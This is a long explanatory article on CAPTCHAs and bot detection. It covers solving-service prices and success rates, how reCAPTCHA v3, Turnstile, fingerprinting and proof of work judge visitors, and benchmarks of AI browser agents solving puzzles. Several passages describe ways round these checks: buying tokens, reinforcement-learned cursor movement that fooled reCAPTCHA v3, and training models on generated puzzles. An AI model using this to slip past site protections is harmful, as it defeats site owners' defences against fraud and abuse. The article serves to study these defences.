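Three services returned tokens for reCAPTCHA v2 and Turnstile in 4 to 14 seconds, while the others took between 20 seconds and more than two minutes. Ousat and colleagues interpreted the fastest times as a sign of software, and times in the tens of seconds as a sign of human workers or real browsers. They could not observe how the services produced the tokens, but customers place the same order and receive the same kind of token either way.

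hCaptcha held up better than the other puzzles, partly because so few services would attempt it. On its hard setting, one of the two that did still succeeded every time, and the other, 2Captcha, fell from 100% to 58%. In 2023 all five services in Jin and colleagues' study had listed a price for hCaptcha, and changing its difficulty had made little difference to their speed or success. Three of those five were also among the seven that Ousat and colleagues tested, but no longer offered it. Neither paper explains why. A puzzle that some people can still solve for money may nevertheless become harder to buy solutions for.

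### Why a bought token scores badly

The results for reCAPTCHA v3 have a different cause, since it sets no puzzle. Its score depends on the browser that requests the token, including signs of that browser's behavior and history. If a solving service requests the token, the score describes the service's browser, and the customer receives a genuine token with a poor score. A human worker can still get a poor score if their browser looks suspicious. In 2023 some services charged more for reCAPTCHA v3 tokens from workers whose browsers could obtain higher scores.

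In the 2026 tests, three of the seven services returned tokens in under 18 seconds but never scored above 0.5. Ousat and colleagues think these services generated tokens on their own machines, with little of the history the score depends on. The other four succeeded in 26%, 30%, 41% and 63% of trials. The most successful took about 40 seconds per token, which would fit a service that uses real browsers with some history, though again the only evidence is the timing.

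Removing the puzzle is not enough to prevent outsourcing. Turnstile usually shows no puzzle, yet every solving service that offered to solve it succeeded every time, presumably because a service can easily supply a browser that Turnstile accepts. A browser with a long history of ordinary use is harder for a service to supply on demand. But a browser agent requests the token from the browser it is using, so its owner can give it a browser with such a history.

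Earlier results for invisible checks looked worse for defenders. Gao and colleagues reported an average success rate above 96% on five websites, two of which used reCAPTCHA. But those sites may have accepted scores below 0.5, and the paper doesn't report the tokens' scores.

### Which abuses the price deters

2Captcha charges between $1.45 and $2.99 per 1,000 solutions, so an attacker who needs 100,000 pays between $145 and $299. Whether that price deters the attacker depends on what each protected action is worth and how often the site demands a new solution.

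Spam on an obscure blog may earn less per comment than a solver charges, so a CAPTCHA may be all such a blog needs. The margin is narrower for email spam. Using an estimate that each message earned $0.00001, Motoyama and colleagues calculated that an account that cost a tenth of a cent to open would break even after about 100 messages. At 2Captcha's prices, it would take between 145 and 299. These figures are rough because the revenue estimate came from one study of a different way of sending spam, but an email provider could make spam accounts unprofitable by closing them before they broke even.

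Attackers testing stolen passwords spend most of their money on failed attempts. If one password in 1,000 works, as in the earlier example, each working account costs between $1.45 and $2.99. At that price, accounts that sell for a dollar are unprofitable, but bank accounts are still well worth stealing. If only one in 10,000 works, the cost per account rises to between $14.50 and $29.90.

The same price hardly affects abuse that earns a lot per success. A scalper who expects to make $20 on a ticket can easily afford a third of a cent at the checkout. Scraping falls somewhere in between. If a site sets one puzzle per session, a scraper may get thousands of pages for each solution. A puzzle on every page would raise the scraper's cost to between $1.45 and $2.99 per 1,000 pages, but it would also anger other visitors.

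reCAPTCHA v3 raises the price, but not always by much. 2Captcha's tokens passed in 26% of trials. If a customer had to pay for the failures as well, 100,000 successes would take about 385,000 tokens and cost between $558 and $1,150. At the three services whose tokens never passed, no number of purchases would have been enough.

The Storm-1152 case shows that the price of solving CAPTCHAs may do little to deter a large operation. GeekWire's *Microsoft targets CAPTCHA cracking bot ring allegedly responsible for 750M bogus accounts* reports that the group's bots created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, many of which Microsoft shut down within hours. The two services in Jin and colleagues' study that did not reject FunCaptcha as unsolvable charged $2.50 and $3 per 1,000 solutions. At those prices, 750 million solutions, one per account, would have cost about $1.9 million to $2.3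 million. Storm-1152 presumably paid less because it had its own software.

Other checks can cost an attacker far more than the puzzle. In Gao and colleagues' survey, the cheapest phone number for receiving a verification code cost 1.5 cents, ten times as much as the cheapest CAPTCHA solution. Gmail accounts once sold for about $8 per 1,000 on the underground market. Google then began to require a code sent by text message when it saw signs of bulk registration, such as several sign-ups from one network address. By 2010 the accounts were hard to buy at any price. Motoyama and colleagues recommended giving everyone a CAPTCHA at first and adding the more expensive and intrusive check at the point where an attacker would otherwise begin to make a profit.

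## How does a site judge a visitor without showing a puzzle?

A site has to sort visitors before it asks them for anything if it wants to save its demanding checks for suspicious ones. Google began doing this for reCAPTCHA in 2013, with software that examined a visitor's behaviour before, during and after the CAPTCHA. Over the following decade, this background judgement became more important than the puzzle.

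### From the tick-box to the score

Google introduced the "I'm not a robot" box in December 2014 because its own software could by then read distorted text (Shet, 2014, *Are you a robot?*). Any program can click on a box, so the click proves little, and Google relies on the risk analysis behind it. If the result is inconclusive, the visitor gets a puzzle, which Shet describes as a way to collect more cues.

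Version 3 of reCAPTCHA, released in October 2018, removed the checkbox. Liu (2018) reports in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* that about half of version 2's users had been passing with a single click. The new version returned only a score, so the site had to decide what to do with a suspicious visitor. Liu suggested combining the score with records Google can't see, such as a customer's past transactions. He also asked sites to run version 3 on several pages, because an attacker's pattern is easier to recognise across a whole visit than on one form.

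Cloudflare opened Turnstile to all websites in September 2022. *Announcing Turnstile, a user-friendly, privacy-preserving alternative to CAPTCHA*, by Tatoris, Wolters and colleagues, reports that Cloudflare keeps changing its browser tests and adjusts their difficulty to the visitor. Machine-learning models also compare each visitor with earlier visitors who passed. Cloudflare had already cut its own use of CAPTCHAs by 91% with the same technology.

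When Google moved reCAPTCHA into Cloud Fraud Defense in April 2026, existing customers didn't have to reinstall anything, and according to InfoQ (2026), the scores still arrive through the old reCAPTCHA interfaces. The larger change is that Fraud Defense follows a customer from registration through login to payment, looking for fraud that no single page would reveal. Zhen credits this approach with an average 51% reduction in account takeovers but doesn't explain how Google measured it.

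Version 3 made up 67% of the deployments that Ousat and colleagues detected in their 2026 crawl, but it was on only about 7% of the 350,174 landing pages they examined. Google's versions 2 and 3 together made up 92% of detected deployments. These figures may include sites that collect scores but never act on them. In its guide for site owners, *reCAPTCHA v3*, Google recommends running the check in the background of ordinary pages for analytics, and says a site can watch its scores for a while before choosing a threshold.

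### Before the page loads

A site first receives the visitor's network address, which gives a rough location and often shows whether the connection comes from a home broadband provider or a data centre. The site can also compare the address with lists of those that bots have used before. This stops unsophisticated bots, but others keep changing addresses, as Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*.

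Many people can also share one address. The older system of internet addresses has room for only 4.3 billion, so many providers put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind a single one. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, 2025) found that on Cloudflare's network, bots made 7% of requests on the average shared address, compared with 13.1% on other addresses. Yet Cloudflare's customers restricted traffic from shared addresses three times as often, probably because a thousand people behind one address look like one very busy visitor. The people affected rarely know that they share an address. Many of them live in Africa and in parts of Asia, where providers have few addresses for the number of people online.

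Next, the visitor's software opens an encrypted connection. Its first message, which is unencrypted, lists the encryption methods and optional features that the software supports. Chrome's list differs from a Python script's. The site can compute a short code, called a TLS fingerprint, from the list and use it to identify the kind of software before sending any of the page.

JA3, a TLS fingerprint introduced in 2017, depended on the order of the items in the message a browser sends to start an encrypted connection. In early 2023, Google made Chrome shuffle the list of optional features in that message. One later version of Chrome listed 16 features, which can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders, so JA3 gave the same browser a new fingerprint on almost every connection. JA4, its successor, sorts the list first so that shuffling doesn't change the fingerprint.

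A browser update can make an honest visitor look suspicious by changing the browser's fingerprint. *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, by Bocharov and Martinetti, describes Cloudflare customers who blocked an unfamiliar fingerprint before finding that it belonged to a new browser release. Bots can also imitate a browser's fingerprint. Cloudflare therefore supplements the fingerprint with statistics from the past hour of traffic on its network, such as how many of the requests with that fingerprint came from browsers.

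The request for the page comes with HTTP headers, lines of text that include the visitor's preferred languages and a description of the browser called the user agent. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, the user agent was once so detailed that only one in 1,500 other internet users would share it. Well-behaved crawlers identify themselves in the user agent, but any program can send a false one. The user agent is more useful when a site compares it with other signals. If it describes Chrome but the TLS fingerprint matches a Python script, the visitor is probably a bot.

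Language settings can make an ordinary person stand out too. Berke, Bacis and colleagues collected browser data from 8,400 people in the United States for *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (2024). Hispanic and non-white participants were more likely to have an unusual combination of preferred languages.

### How common properties add up to a rare browser

Once the page has loaded, its scripts can ask the browser about the screen, graphics chip, processor, time zone and much else. Each answer narrows down which browser this could be, and information theory measures by how much. If a share p of all browsers give a certain answer, that answer carries

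−log₂ p bits

of information. Each bit halves the number of browsers that fit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of all visitors share a particular visitor's time zone (2 bits), one in eight has the same screen size (3 bits), one in 16 the same browser version (4 bits) and one in 32 the same graphics chip (5 bits). None of these traits is unusual, but together they make 14 bits, so only one browser in 2¹⁴, or 16,384, has all four. That would be about six among 100,000 visitors.

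Eckersley explained in 2010 in *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?*, the first large study of the subject, that adding bits in this way works only if the properties are independent. Once a site knows that a visitor has an iPhone, it learns almost nothing more from an Apple graphics chip. An Intel graphics chip would be very informative, because that combination shouldn't exist. Eckersley found 378 browsers that had an iPhone's user agent and the Flash player, which iPhones didn't support. Another 72 had Firefox's user agent but a storage feature of Internet Explorer. Each property was common enough by itself, but the mismatch showed that the user agent was false.

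Berke and colleagues, at MIT and Google, measured 13 properties in December 2023. The bits in this table are averages over all participants.

| Property | Different values | People with a value nobody else had | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics hardware (detailed name) | 654 | 3.2% | 6.8 |
| Screen resolution | 572 | 4.5% | 5.5 |
| User agent | 434 | 2.8% | 4.6 |
| Number of processor cores | 24 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
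| Time zone | 49 | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| Preferred languages | 264 | 2.4% | 1.7 |
| Memory | 7 | 0% | 1.6 |
| All 13 properties together | 5,973 | 60.2% | 12.1 |

No single property picked out more than one person in 20, but the full set picked out three in five. The 13 separate figures add up to 33.5 bits. The combined figure is much lower, partly because the properties overlap and partly because the sample size limits it. Thirteen bits are enough to tell 8,400 people apart, so the average couldn't have gone any higher. A larger sample might show more bits but fewer unique browsers.

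The share of browsers with a unique fingerprint also depends on who is sampled. In Eckersley's sample of 470,161 browsers, mostly from people interested in privacy, 83.6% were unique. Berke and colleagues cite a 2018 study on a French news site, by Gómez-Boix and colleagues, in which only 33.6% of more than two million fingerprints were unique. Browser makers have also reduced what a site can learn. In 2010, the list of installed plug-ins provided 15.4 bits of identifying information, according to figures from Eckersley's study that Mozilla reproduces, but Chrome now returns the same list for everyone.

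Since so many people have a unique browser, rarity alone is poor evidence of a bot. A fingerprint is more useful for exposing contradictions and for recognising a machine that has changed its address or deleted its cookies. Recognition can still work after some changes to the browser. Among Eckersley's returning visitors, 37.4% had a different fingerprint at least once. When a simple program guessed which old fingerprint a new one matched, it was right 99.1% of the time.

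Trying to avoid fingerprinting can make a person easier to spot. Eckersley could recognise browsers with a Flash blocker because they listed Flash among their plug-ins but did not return the fonts that Flash normally supplies. Such tools hide people well only if many others use them. In the 2023 data, older people and those with lower incomes were easier to single out, so a check that treats unusual browsers as suspicious may bother them more often.

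### Automation, movement and history

The scripts on a page can also check for signs that software is operating the browser. The simplest scrapers never run those scripts, so the site receives no results from them, but a person who has turned scripts off for privacy may look much the same. Automation frameworks such as Selenium and Playwright do run the scripts, because they control a real browser. Detecting them depends on smaller signs, such as missing plug-ins, an odd set of fonts or traces of the framework itself.

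Cursor movements and typing show how a visitor produced an answer. According to Fayolle and colleagues, reCAPTCHA analyses cursor movements. People tend to move the cursor in curves, pause and overshoot, while a crude script may click without moving it at all. But a real person can also look like a script, because some people navigate entirely by keyboard and password managers fill in login forms faster than anyone could type.

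Researchers soon taught programs to move like people. Ousat and colleagues describe two attacks on version 3 that used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and favours those that earn a reward. In 2019, Akrout and colleagues simplified the page to a grid on which the pointer moved from cell to cell, and their program learned paths that earned a passing score 97.4% of the time. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used the version 3 score as the reward and trained their program over months of real interactions. It escaped detection up to 99.6% of the time. A score helps such a program more than a pass or fail result does, because it shows whether the latest change was an improvement.

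Both attacks were designed to get a good score through movement. In the 2026 tests by Ousat and colleagues, the score depended much more on the browser's history than on movement.

Of the signals a site can check, a visitor's history takes the longest to build up. Cookies show that a browser has been to the site before, and a long-used account links it to years of ordinary activity. A new bot on a rented server has neither, but the same is true of a person who has just bought a computer, opened a private window or cleared their cookies.

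### The privacy objection

reCAPTCHA's interest in a visitor's history is controversial because Google earns much of its money from advertising. Cloudflare used reCAPTCHA until April 2020, then switched to hCaptcha, partly over worries that Google might use the data to target advertisements. Google replied that it never used the data for personalised advertising.

When Tatoris and colleagues announced Turnstile, they wrote, citing security researchers, that Google gives a higher score to visitors with a Google cookie. They acknowledged Google's statement about advertising but argued that sites still had to hand their visitors' data to "an ad sales company". Cloudflare had a competing product to promote, but part of the objection stands even if Google keeps its word, because people who avoid Google's services may face more checks on websites unrelated to Google. *Dazed & Confused*, the 2023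 study of reCAPTCHA users, went further and argued that version 2 offers little protection against bots and mainly serves to track people.

Cloudflare promised that Turnstile would never look for cookies or use them to collect or store information. It also says in its current documentation that Turnstile processes only data "strictly necessary" for security and doesn't read what visitors type into forms. But Turnstile does examine headers and browser characteristics. People can't change their graphics chip as easily as they can delete a cookie. When Berke and colleagues surveyed 12,461 people, 70% said that fingerprinting and tracking concerned them, but only 43% thought they understood how fingerprinting works.

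Ignoring cookies may make a check easier to get past. Solving services did far better against Turnstile than against reCAPTCHA v3, although the two products differ in more than their use of cookies. These services struggle to supply a personal history, but a provider can't check for one without collecting information about people.

### Proof of work

A site can also slow bots down without learning anything about its visitors. Proof of work makes the visitor's computer complete a calculation before it receives the page. Anubis, a free program that sites use against scrapers, does this with SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a code of fixed length. The computer must find a text whose code fits a required pattern, and the only known practical way to do that is to try one text after another.

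In the usual form of proof of work, the site sends the browser a piece of text. The browser appends a number to the text, computes a code from the result, and repeats this with different numbers until the code starts with enough zeros. Each character of the code has 16 possible values, so finding a code with four leading zeros takes 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average. The site needs only one calculation to check the answer.

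If the calculation takes one second per page, a reader would barely notice, but a scraper that wanted a million pages would need 278 hours of processor time. At five cents an hour for a rented processor, that would cost about $14, or 1.4 cents per 1,000 pages. 2Captcha charges roughly 100 times as much for 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs. Making the calculation 100 times harder would close the gap, but each reader would then wait 100 seconds, and longer on an old phone.

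Proof of work is therefore better suited to discouraging bulk scraping than to protecting a bank account. It also blocks simple programs that can't run scripts, but a bot with a full browser can do the calculation as a person's browser does, or pass it to a faster machine. Fayolle and colleagues note that Anubis's documentation recommends combining proof of work with stronger methods such as fingerprinting. Turnstile's tests include both proof of work and proof of space, which uses memory or storage instead of processor time.

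### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Google doesn't publish the formula reCAPTCHA v3 uses to turn a visitor's signals into a score between 0 and 1. It advises sites to start with a threshold of 0.5 and adjust it to their own traffic. A higher threshold stops more bots but also blocks more people whose browsers look unusual.

Google advises sites to act behind the scenes instead of blocking everyone with a low score. For example, a site might ask for an emailed code at login, and a social network might send a suspicious comment to a moderator. This matters because even an accurate check can block more people than bots when bots are rare.

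In this example, which uses invented figures, a site wants to keep out all AI agents and other bots. Its check catches 90% of bots and wrongly stops 2% of people. The table shows what happens in 10,000 visits if AI agents make 1% of them, and if bots of all kinds make 30%.

| | 1% agents | 30% bots |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by agents or bots | 100 | 3,000 |
| Agents or bots stopped | 90 | 2,700 |
| Visits by people | 9,900 | 7,000 |
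| People stopped | 198 | 140 |
| People as a share of all those stopped | 69% | 5% |

In both columns, the check is 45 times as likely to stop a given agent as a given person, but in the first column people outnumber agents by 99 to one. For people to make up less than half of the visitors stopped there, the site would have to cut its error rate for people from 2% to below 0.91% while still catching 90% of the agents.

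Fayolle and colleagues cite estimates that bots make up between 30% and 50% of web traffic, so 30% is a realistic figure for bots as a whole. A provider that tested this check on traffic with that share of bots could truthfully report that 95% of the visitors it stopped were bots. But a site that used the same check to look for a small number of AI agents would mostly stop its own customers. Cloudflare reports that bots make 94% of login attempts on its network. On a login page with that share, only about one stop in 700 would affect a person.

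A person's average chance of being stopped is 2% in either column, but some people are probably stopped by mistake far more often than others. Someone who shares an IP address with a thousand strangers, clears their cookies and uses an unusual browser may look suspicious on many sites.

A second check can correct many of these mistakes. If the site in the first column gave a puzzle to all 288 visitors it stopped, and people passed it nine times in ten, about 20 people would remain locked out instead of 198. The number of agents still locked out would depend on how well they solved the puzzle.

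## How well do current AI models solve CAPTCHA puzzles?

In June 2026, the strongest AI model in one detailed test solved 90% of the CAPTCHA puzzles on an uncluttered page. The model passed fewer than a quarter when the test also checked how it produced its answers.

Many browser agents now run on vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. These models were trained on many kinds of material, so unlike the earlier solvers, they can attempt an unfamiliar puzzle by reading its instructions.

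### One model for many puzzles

Teoh, Lin and colleagues, in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025), tested whether a provider whose CAPTCHA had been broken could still recover by changing the puzzle. Their program, Halligan, uses existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no training on any particular CAPTCHA.

Halligan treats each puzzle as a search. It turns the instruction into a goal and the puzzle into a set of possible answers, then looks for the answer that best meets the goal. For a slider, the possible answers are positions of the handle, and the goal might be a picture with no gap. For a grid of photographs, the possible answers are the squares a visitor could select.

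The program solved 1,577 of 2,600 puzzles, or 60.7%, across 26 types. It also spent 30 days as a worker at 2Captcha, where it solved 70.6% of puzzles it had not seen before. Of the 26 types it encountered there, 17 were not in the first test. It took a median of 4.5 seconds to work out an answer and 6.3 seconds to enter it, which was fast enough to pass for a person.

The project's website, also titled *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, sorts the 1,023 failures by cause. Only 37 came from misunderstanding the instructions. In 488 cases the model compared possible answers and chose a wrong one, and 218 failures came from misleading results from the object-detection software it used. The other 280 were near misses, such as one wrong character or a slider a few pixels off.

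A provider can no longer count on a new puzzle to stop bots for long, because Halligan can usually interpret it at first sight. Halligan did struggle with puzzles that change on their own while the visitor watches, and with ones that need expert knowledge, such as a chess problem on the site Lichess that would also keep out many people.

### The gap in 2025

Three months before Halligan's publication, *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a much wider gap between people and machines. Its 225 puzzles covered 20 types, such as dragging a slider, adding up dice and clicking icons in a given order. It left out distorted text and simple image classification, which basic programs could already handle.

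People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best browser agent, running on OpenAI's o3, solved 40%, and agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25%. These figures are rough because each run included only one puzzle of each of the 20 types, so a single puzzle was worth about five percentage points. None of the nine models solved the slider, the dice, the ordered icons or six other types.

The o3 agent's run cost $66.40. Even if the run had covered all 225 puzzles, each would have cost about 30 cents, roughly 100 times 2Captcha's top price. An attacker who only wanted solved puzzles had little reason to use a general agent at that time.

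Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested somewhat newer models on Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2. Roundtable sells systems for verifying that visitors are human, so it has an interest in the outcome. Over 75 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. The agents were told to stop after five puzzles but often lost count and continued.

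The type of puzzle mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47% of grids with fixed pictures, 21% of grids that replace a picture after a click, and none of the puzzles that divide one photograph into 16 squares. In the 16-square puzzles, all three models nearly always marked a rectangle of squares, whatever the shape of the object. The Roundtable researchers found this kind the easiest, since a person who spots one square of a motorcycle can follow its outline into the next.

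In 2024, a specialised program by Plesner and colleagues had passed the test on the same page in every run, although it could attempt as many puzzles as it needed. A general agent's failure on reCAPTCHA v2 therefore doesn't mean that other software can't solve it.

### Ten families of puzzle under four conditions

The most detailed comparison of 2026 comes from Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification". They ran eight models as agents that looked at a page, acted on it and then saw the result. The ten families of puzzle were:

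- typing distorted text
- clicking objects in a photograph in a given order
- clicking symbols in a given order
- dragging a slider to close a gap
- dragging a jigsaw piece into place
- choosing the patch that completes a picture
- choosing all pictures of a given category
- swapping misplaced tiles to restore an image
- moving pieces on a small board to make five in a row
- solving a logic or arithmetic problem

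Each puzzle family appeared on both a clean page and a page cluttered with ordinary web content or decoy buttons. Five families also had harder variants. Eight families had process checks, which accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags supported it.

| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder variants (5 families) | Clean page (8 families) | Same 8 with process checks |
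|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 10% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 4% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.5% |

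On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 96% on eight of the ten families. Its average was 90% because it scored only 55.5% on the ordered symbols and 63% on the board. Distorted text was the easiest family overall, and four of the eight models solved every puzzle in it.

Most models did moderately worse on cluttered pages. Some agents clicked on other parts of the page, and others seemed to click where the puzzle would have been on a clean page. But GPT-5.4 did slightly better with clutter, and its slider score rose from 68.5% to 100%. Decoy buttons probably don't make a slider easier to drag, so individual scores in this benchmark may be noisy.

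The harder variants had smaller slider handles, tighter tolerances, blurrier or more numerous choices, and two pairs of swapped tiles instead of one. They covered only five puzzle families and left out the two that Claude Opus 4.6 was worst at, so its fall from 90% to 62% understates their effect. On those five families, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from an average of 97.8% on clean pages to 62%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 73.7% to 24%, and GPT-5.4 from 79.2% to 37%.

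The process checks changed the ranking as well as the scores. They looked for different evidence in different families:

- For sliders and jigsaws, they required a continuous drag.
- For ordered clicks, they rejected positions that were too regular around the centres of the targets.
- For choosing pictures or patches, they looked for the same wrong selection made again and again.
- For tiles and boards, they required every move to be legal.

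Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost three-quarters of its successes under these rules, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost just over a third. Gemini scored 88% on the board puzzle without the checks and 90% with them. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 96.5% to zero on the tiles.

Song and colleagues wrote these rules for a simulator and don't claim that the rules reproduce a commercial provider's bot detection. They also don't report how people scored. A site would need to know how many of its customers such checks would reject before using them.

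### How a correct answer fails on a slider

A slider puzzle shows a picture with a piece missing, and the visitor drags a handle until the piece fills the gap. The agent first takes a screenshot and finds the puzzle, the handle and the gap. It then has to estimate how far the piece must move, for example 180 pixels to the right, and drag the handle that distance.

Suppose the piece in a slider puzzle must move 180 pixels, with a tolerance of five, and the model estimates 172. The model has identified the gap and the task correctly, but the piece stops eight pixels short. A person would see this and nudge the handle. An agent can also take another screenshot and correct the position, but Song and colleagues found that some agents overshot or repeated the same misjudged drag.

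Claude Opus 4.6 usually avoided these errors, solving 98.25% of sliders on a clean page. Its score dropped to 65.25% with a smaller handle and a tighter tolerance.

With process checks it passed only 10%. These checks examined the record of the drag for a start, an end, enough movement and no sudden jumps. If an agent's software moves the handle from start to finish in a single leap, the check rejects the answer even if the piece sits exactly in the gap. HLL's slider rules required only a plausible drag and did not test for subtler differences between people and agents, such as the rhythm of their movements.

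Precision and the ability to pass process checks were separate skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the harder sliders, but it passed 48.25% of the sliders with process checks, nearly five times Claude Opus 4.6's rate. All the models worked in the same environment, so the difference in pass rates probably comes from the actions they chose.

### Why models fail puzzles they understand

AI agents can describe where to click in a CAPTCHA and still click the wrong place. In one puzzle, the agent had to put a dot at the end of a car's path. The o3 agent described the right place, then kept clicking near the middle of the path. Luo, who helped build Open CaptchaWorld, says in an article from his university that agents more often lacked intuition and motor control than the ability to recognise things, where he had expected trouble (MBZUAI, *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check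 for AI agents*, 2025).

Fehrensen and Hubler (2026), in *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, measured how far models' clicks landed from their targets. One type of puzzle shows several coloured rings, only one of which has a gap, and accepts clicks within 30 pixels of that ring. In one case, Grok 4.20 correctly described the target as a cyan ring in the lower centre but clicked too far from it. Its clicks missed by 97 pixels on average, and it solved one puzzle out of ten. GPT-4o missed by 105 pixels on average and solved two. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all ten with an average error of four pixels or less, so not all models have this weakness.

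Models have similar trouble with rotation. When the researchers asked how far to turn a picture, with eight possible answers, GPT-4o and Grok were each right once in ten tries, about as often as chance. When the models could instead choose among eight pictures already turned to different angles, GPT-4o got five out of ten right and Grok six or seven. They could often recognise a correct alignment but couldn't work out the turn that would produce it.

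**Ordered selection.** The eight models in HLL had their lowest average score, 21%, on clicking symbols in a given order. Every click has to be right, so a model that gets each click right 86% of the time will complete a sequence of four only 55% of the time, which is about how often Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded.

However, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 96.5% of the sequences when the targets were objects in a photograph, so the order itself may not be the main problem. Small symbols are probably harder for it to tell apart.

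**Counting.** Halligan's near misses included totals that were off by one, and no agent in Open CaptchaWorld could add up the dice, although o3 could total the darts on a board. Models also make numbering mistakes. Fehrensen and Hubler asked which squares in a grid of nine contained insects. Grok 4.20 found an insect on the left of the middle row, which is square 4, but reported square 5. In other cases it gave numbers that didn't exist, such as 10. It solved one in ten of these puzzles with its reasoning mode off and nine in ten with it on, because it then numbered the squares correctly.

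Many puzzles change as the visitor works on them, so an agent has to keep track of what it has done and what is left. In Roundtable's test, agents often mistook a replacement picture for an error message, then undid or repeated their earlier clicks until time ran out. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 96.5% to 40% on harder tile puzzles with two pairs to swap.

Some agents solve the puzzle but never submit the answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaArena*, tested a small version of Qwen3.5, an openly available model, on 20 types of puzzle. It averaged 56.6% on the four types that submit automatically, but scored 0.5% or less on each of the 16 types where it had to press a button. Its overall average of 11.4% may therefore understate how well it can see the puzzles.

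**Time limits.** GPT-5 did worst in Roundtable's test largely because it thought for too long. It wrote more reasoning at each step than the other two models and repeatedly selected and deselected the same square, so its puzzles often expired. HLL allowed agents up to 20 minutes per puzzle, more than any real visitor would need, so its scores may overstate how well slow models would do on real websites. Gemini 3.1 Pro took an average of 67 seconds to answer the rotation puzzle.

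### A correct answer overruled

Fehrensen and Hubler wrote a conventional script that solved all ten instances of that rotation puzzle, in 0.006 seconds each. They then let the models call the script as a tool, and GPT-4o and Grok 4.20 got all ten right by repeating its answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven puzzles by itself and eight with the script. The script gave it the correct answer every time, but Gemini rejected that answer twice. One picture, taken from a real website like the others, fitted best at about 129 degrees, but the site accepted only multiples of 45, so the script proposed 135. Because the edges didn't quite meet at that angle, Gemini chose 315 degrees instead, which was a far worse fit.

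*An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini checked a script's answers to ten puzzles and rejected two of them. Gemini had been given a rounded angle, and it rejected the answers because it could detect a six-degree error. When it was given the exact angle, it accepted the script's answer in every case. People usually have a language model supervise a reliable tool to catch mistakes, but the test shows that the model can also reject correct answers. Ten puzzles are too few to make the difference between scores of seven and eight meaningful.

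These puzzles come from darknet sites, whose visitors often turn off scripts in their browsers to avoid tracking. Pogorelec points out that without scripts, a site can't track how a visitor moves the mouse. The site has to rely on the puzzle alone to stop bots, and a few lines of geometry can solve it.

### Newer results and trained solvers

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released stronger models since these tests. The newest models with published HLL scores are Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, while o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are further behind. Current models would probably do better, at least where only the answer counts, although Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, still had trouble with hCaptcha on live websites.

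The newest results, from September 2026, are in CaptchaArena, which uses new images for the same 20 puzzle types as Open CaptchaWorld. On its 4,000 test puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 49.4% and 69.2%, and two people averaged 94.1%. Sixteen months earlier, the best agent on Open CaptchaWorld had scored 40%. The gap between the best agent and people has roughly halved, though the comparison isn't exact because the two tests used different images and gave agents different ways to control the browser.

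Training a model on CAPTCHAs can narrow the gap further at little cost. Zhang and colleagues took the Qwen model that had repeatedly failed to submit its answers and trained it on worked solutions to 12,000 generated puzzles. Its score rose from 11.4% to 70.5%, and further training with automatic feedback added 1.2 points. This put the model, which is small by current standards, slightly ahead of the three commercial models. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports 71.0% on real-world puzzles for a model also trained on program-generated examples.

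Researchers have therefore returned to retraining models, but one model can now cover 20 kinds of puzzle instead of one. It is less certain how well such training carries over to unfamiliar puzzles. Zhang and colleagues note that in an earlier project, ReCAP, training on seven types of puzzle improved overall results on new types, but the models did worse on some of these than they had before training.

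Most of these averages give every type of puzzle the same weight, however rare it is. MirrorCAPTCHA, a 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, weights puzzles by how often they occur on real sites. According to Zhang and colleagues, every agent using the Browser Use framework scored zero on six of its 18 types, apparently because the framework couldn't make fine enough movements. With equal weights, six zeros would limit an agent to 67% even if it solved everything else. If those six types made up only 5% of the puzzles on real sites, the same agent could reach 95% when puzzles were weighted by frequency.

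Success also depends on how many tries a site allows. Before its final round of training, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained solved 70.5% of puzzles on a single try and 86% at least once in five tries. If its failures had been random, five tries would have left only about 0.2% of puzzles unsolved, rather than 14%. Four of the 20 puzzle types accounted for three-fifths of the gap between the model's performance and people's. A provider that used only those four types would stop this model far more often, at least until someone trained it on more examples of them.

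## What decides whether an AI agent passes an invisible check?

An invisible check has no puzzle to solve, so skill at puzzles doesn't help an agent pass it. To find out what does, Ousat and colleagues tested browser agents on the same seven login pages they had used to test CAPTCHA-solving services.

### Agents as their makers supply them

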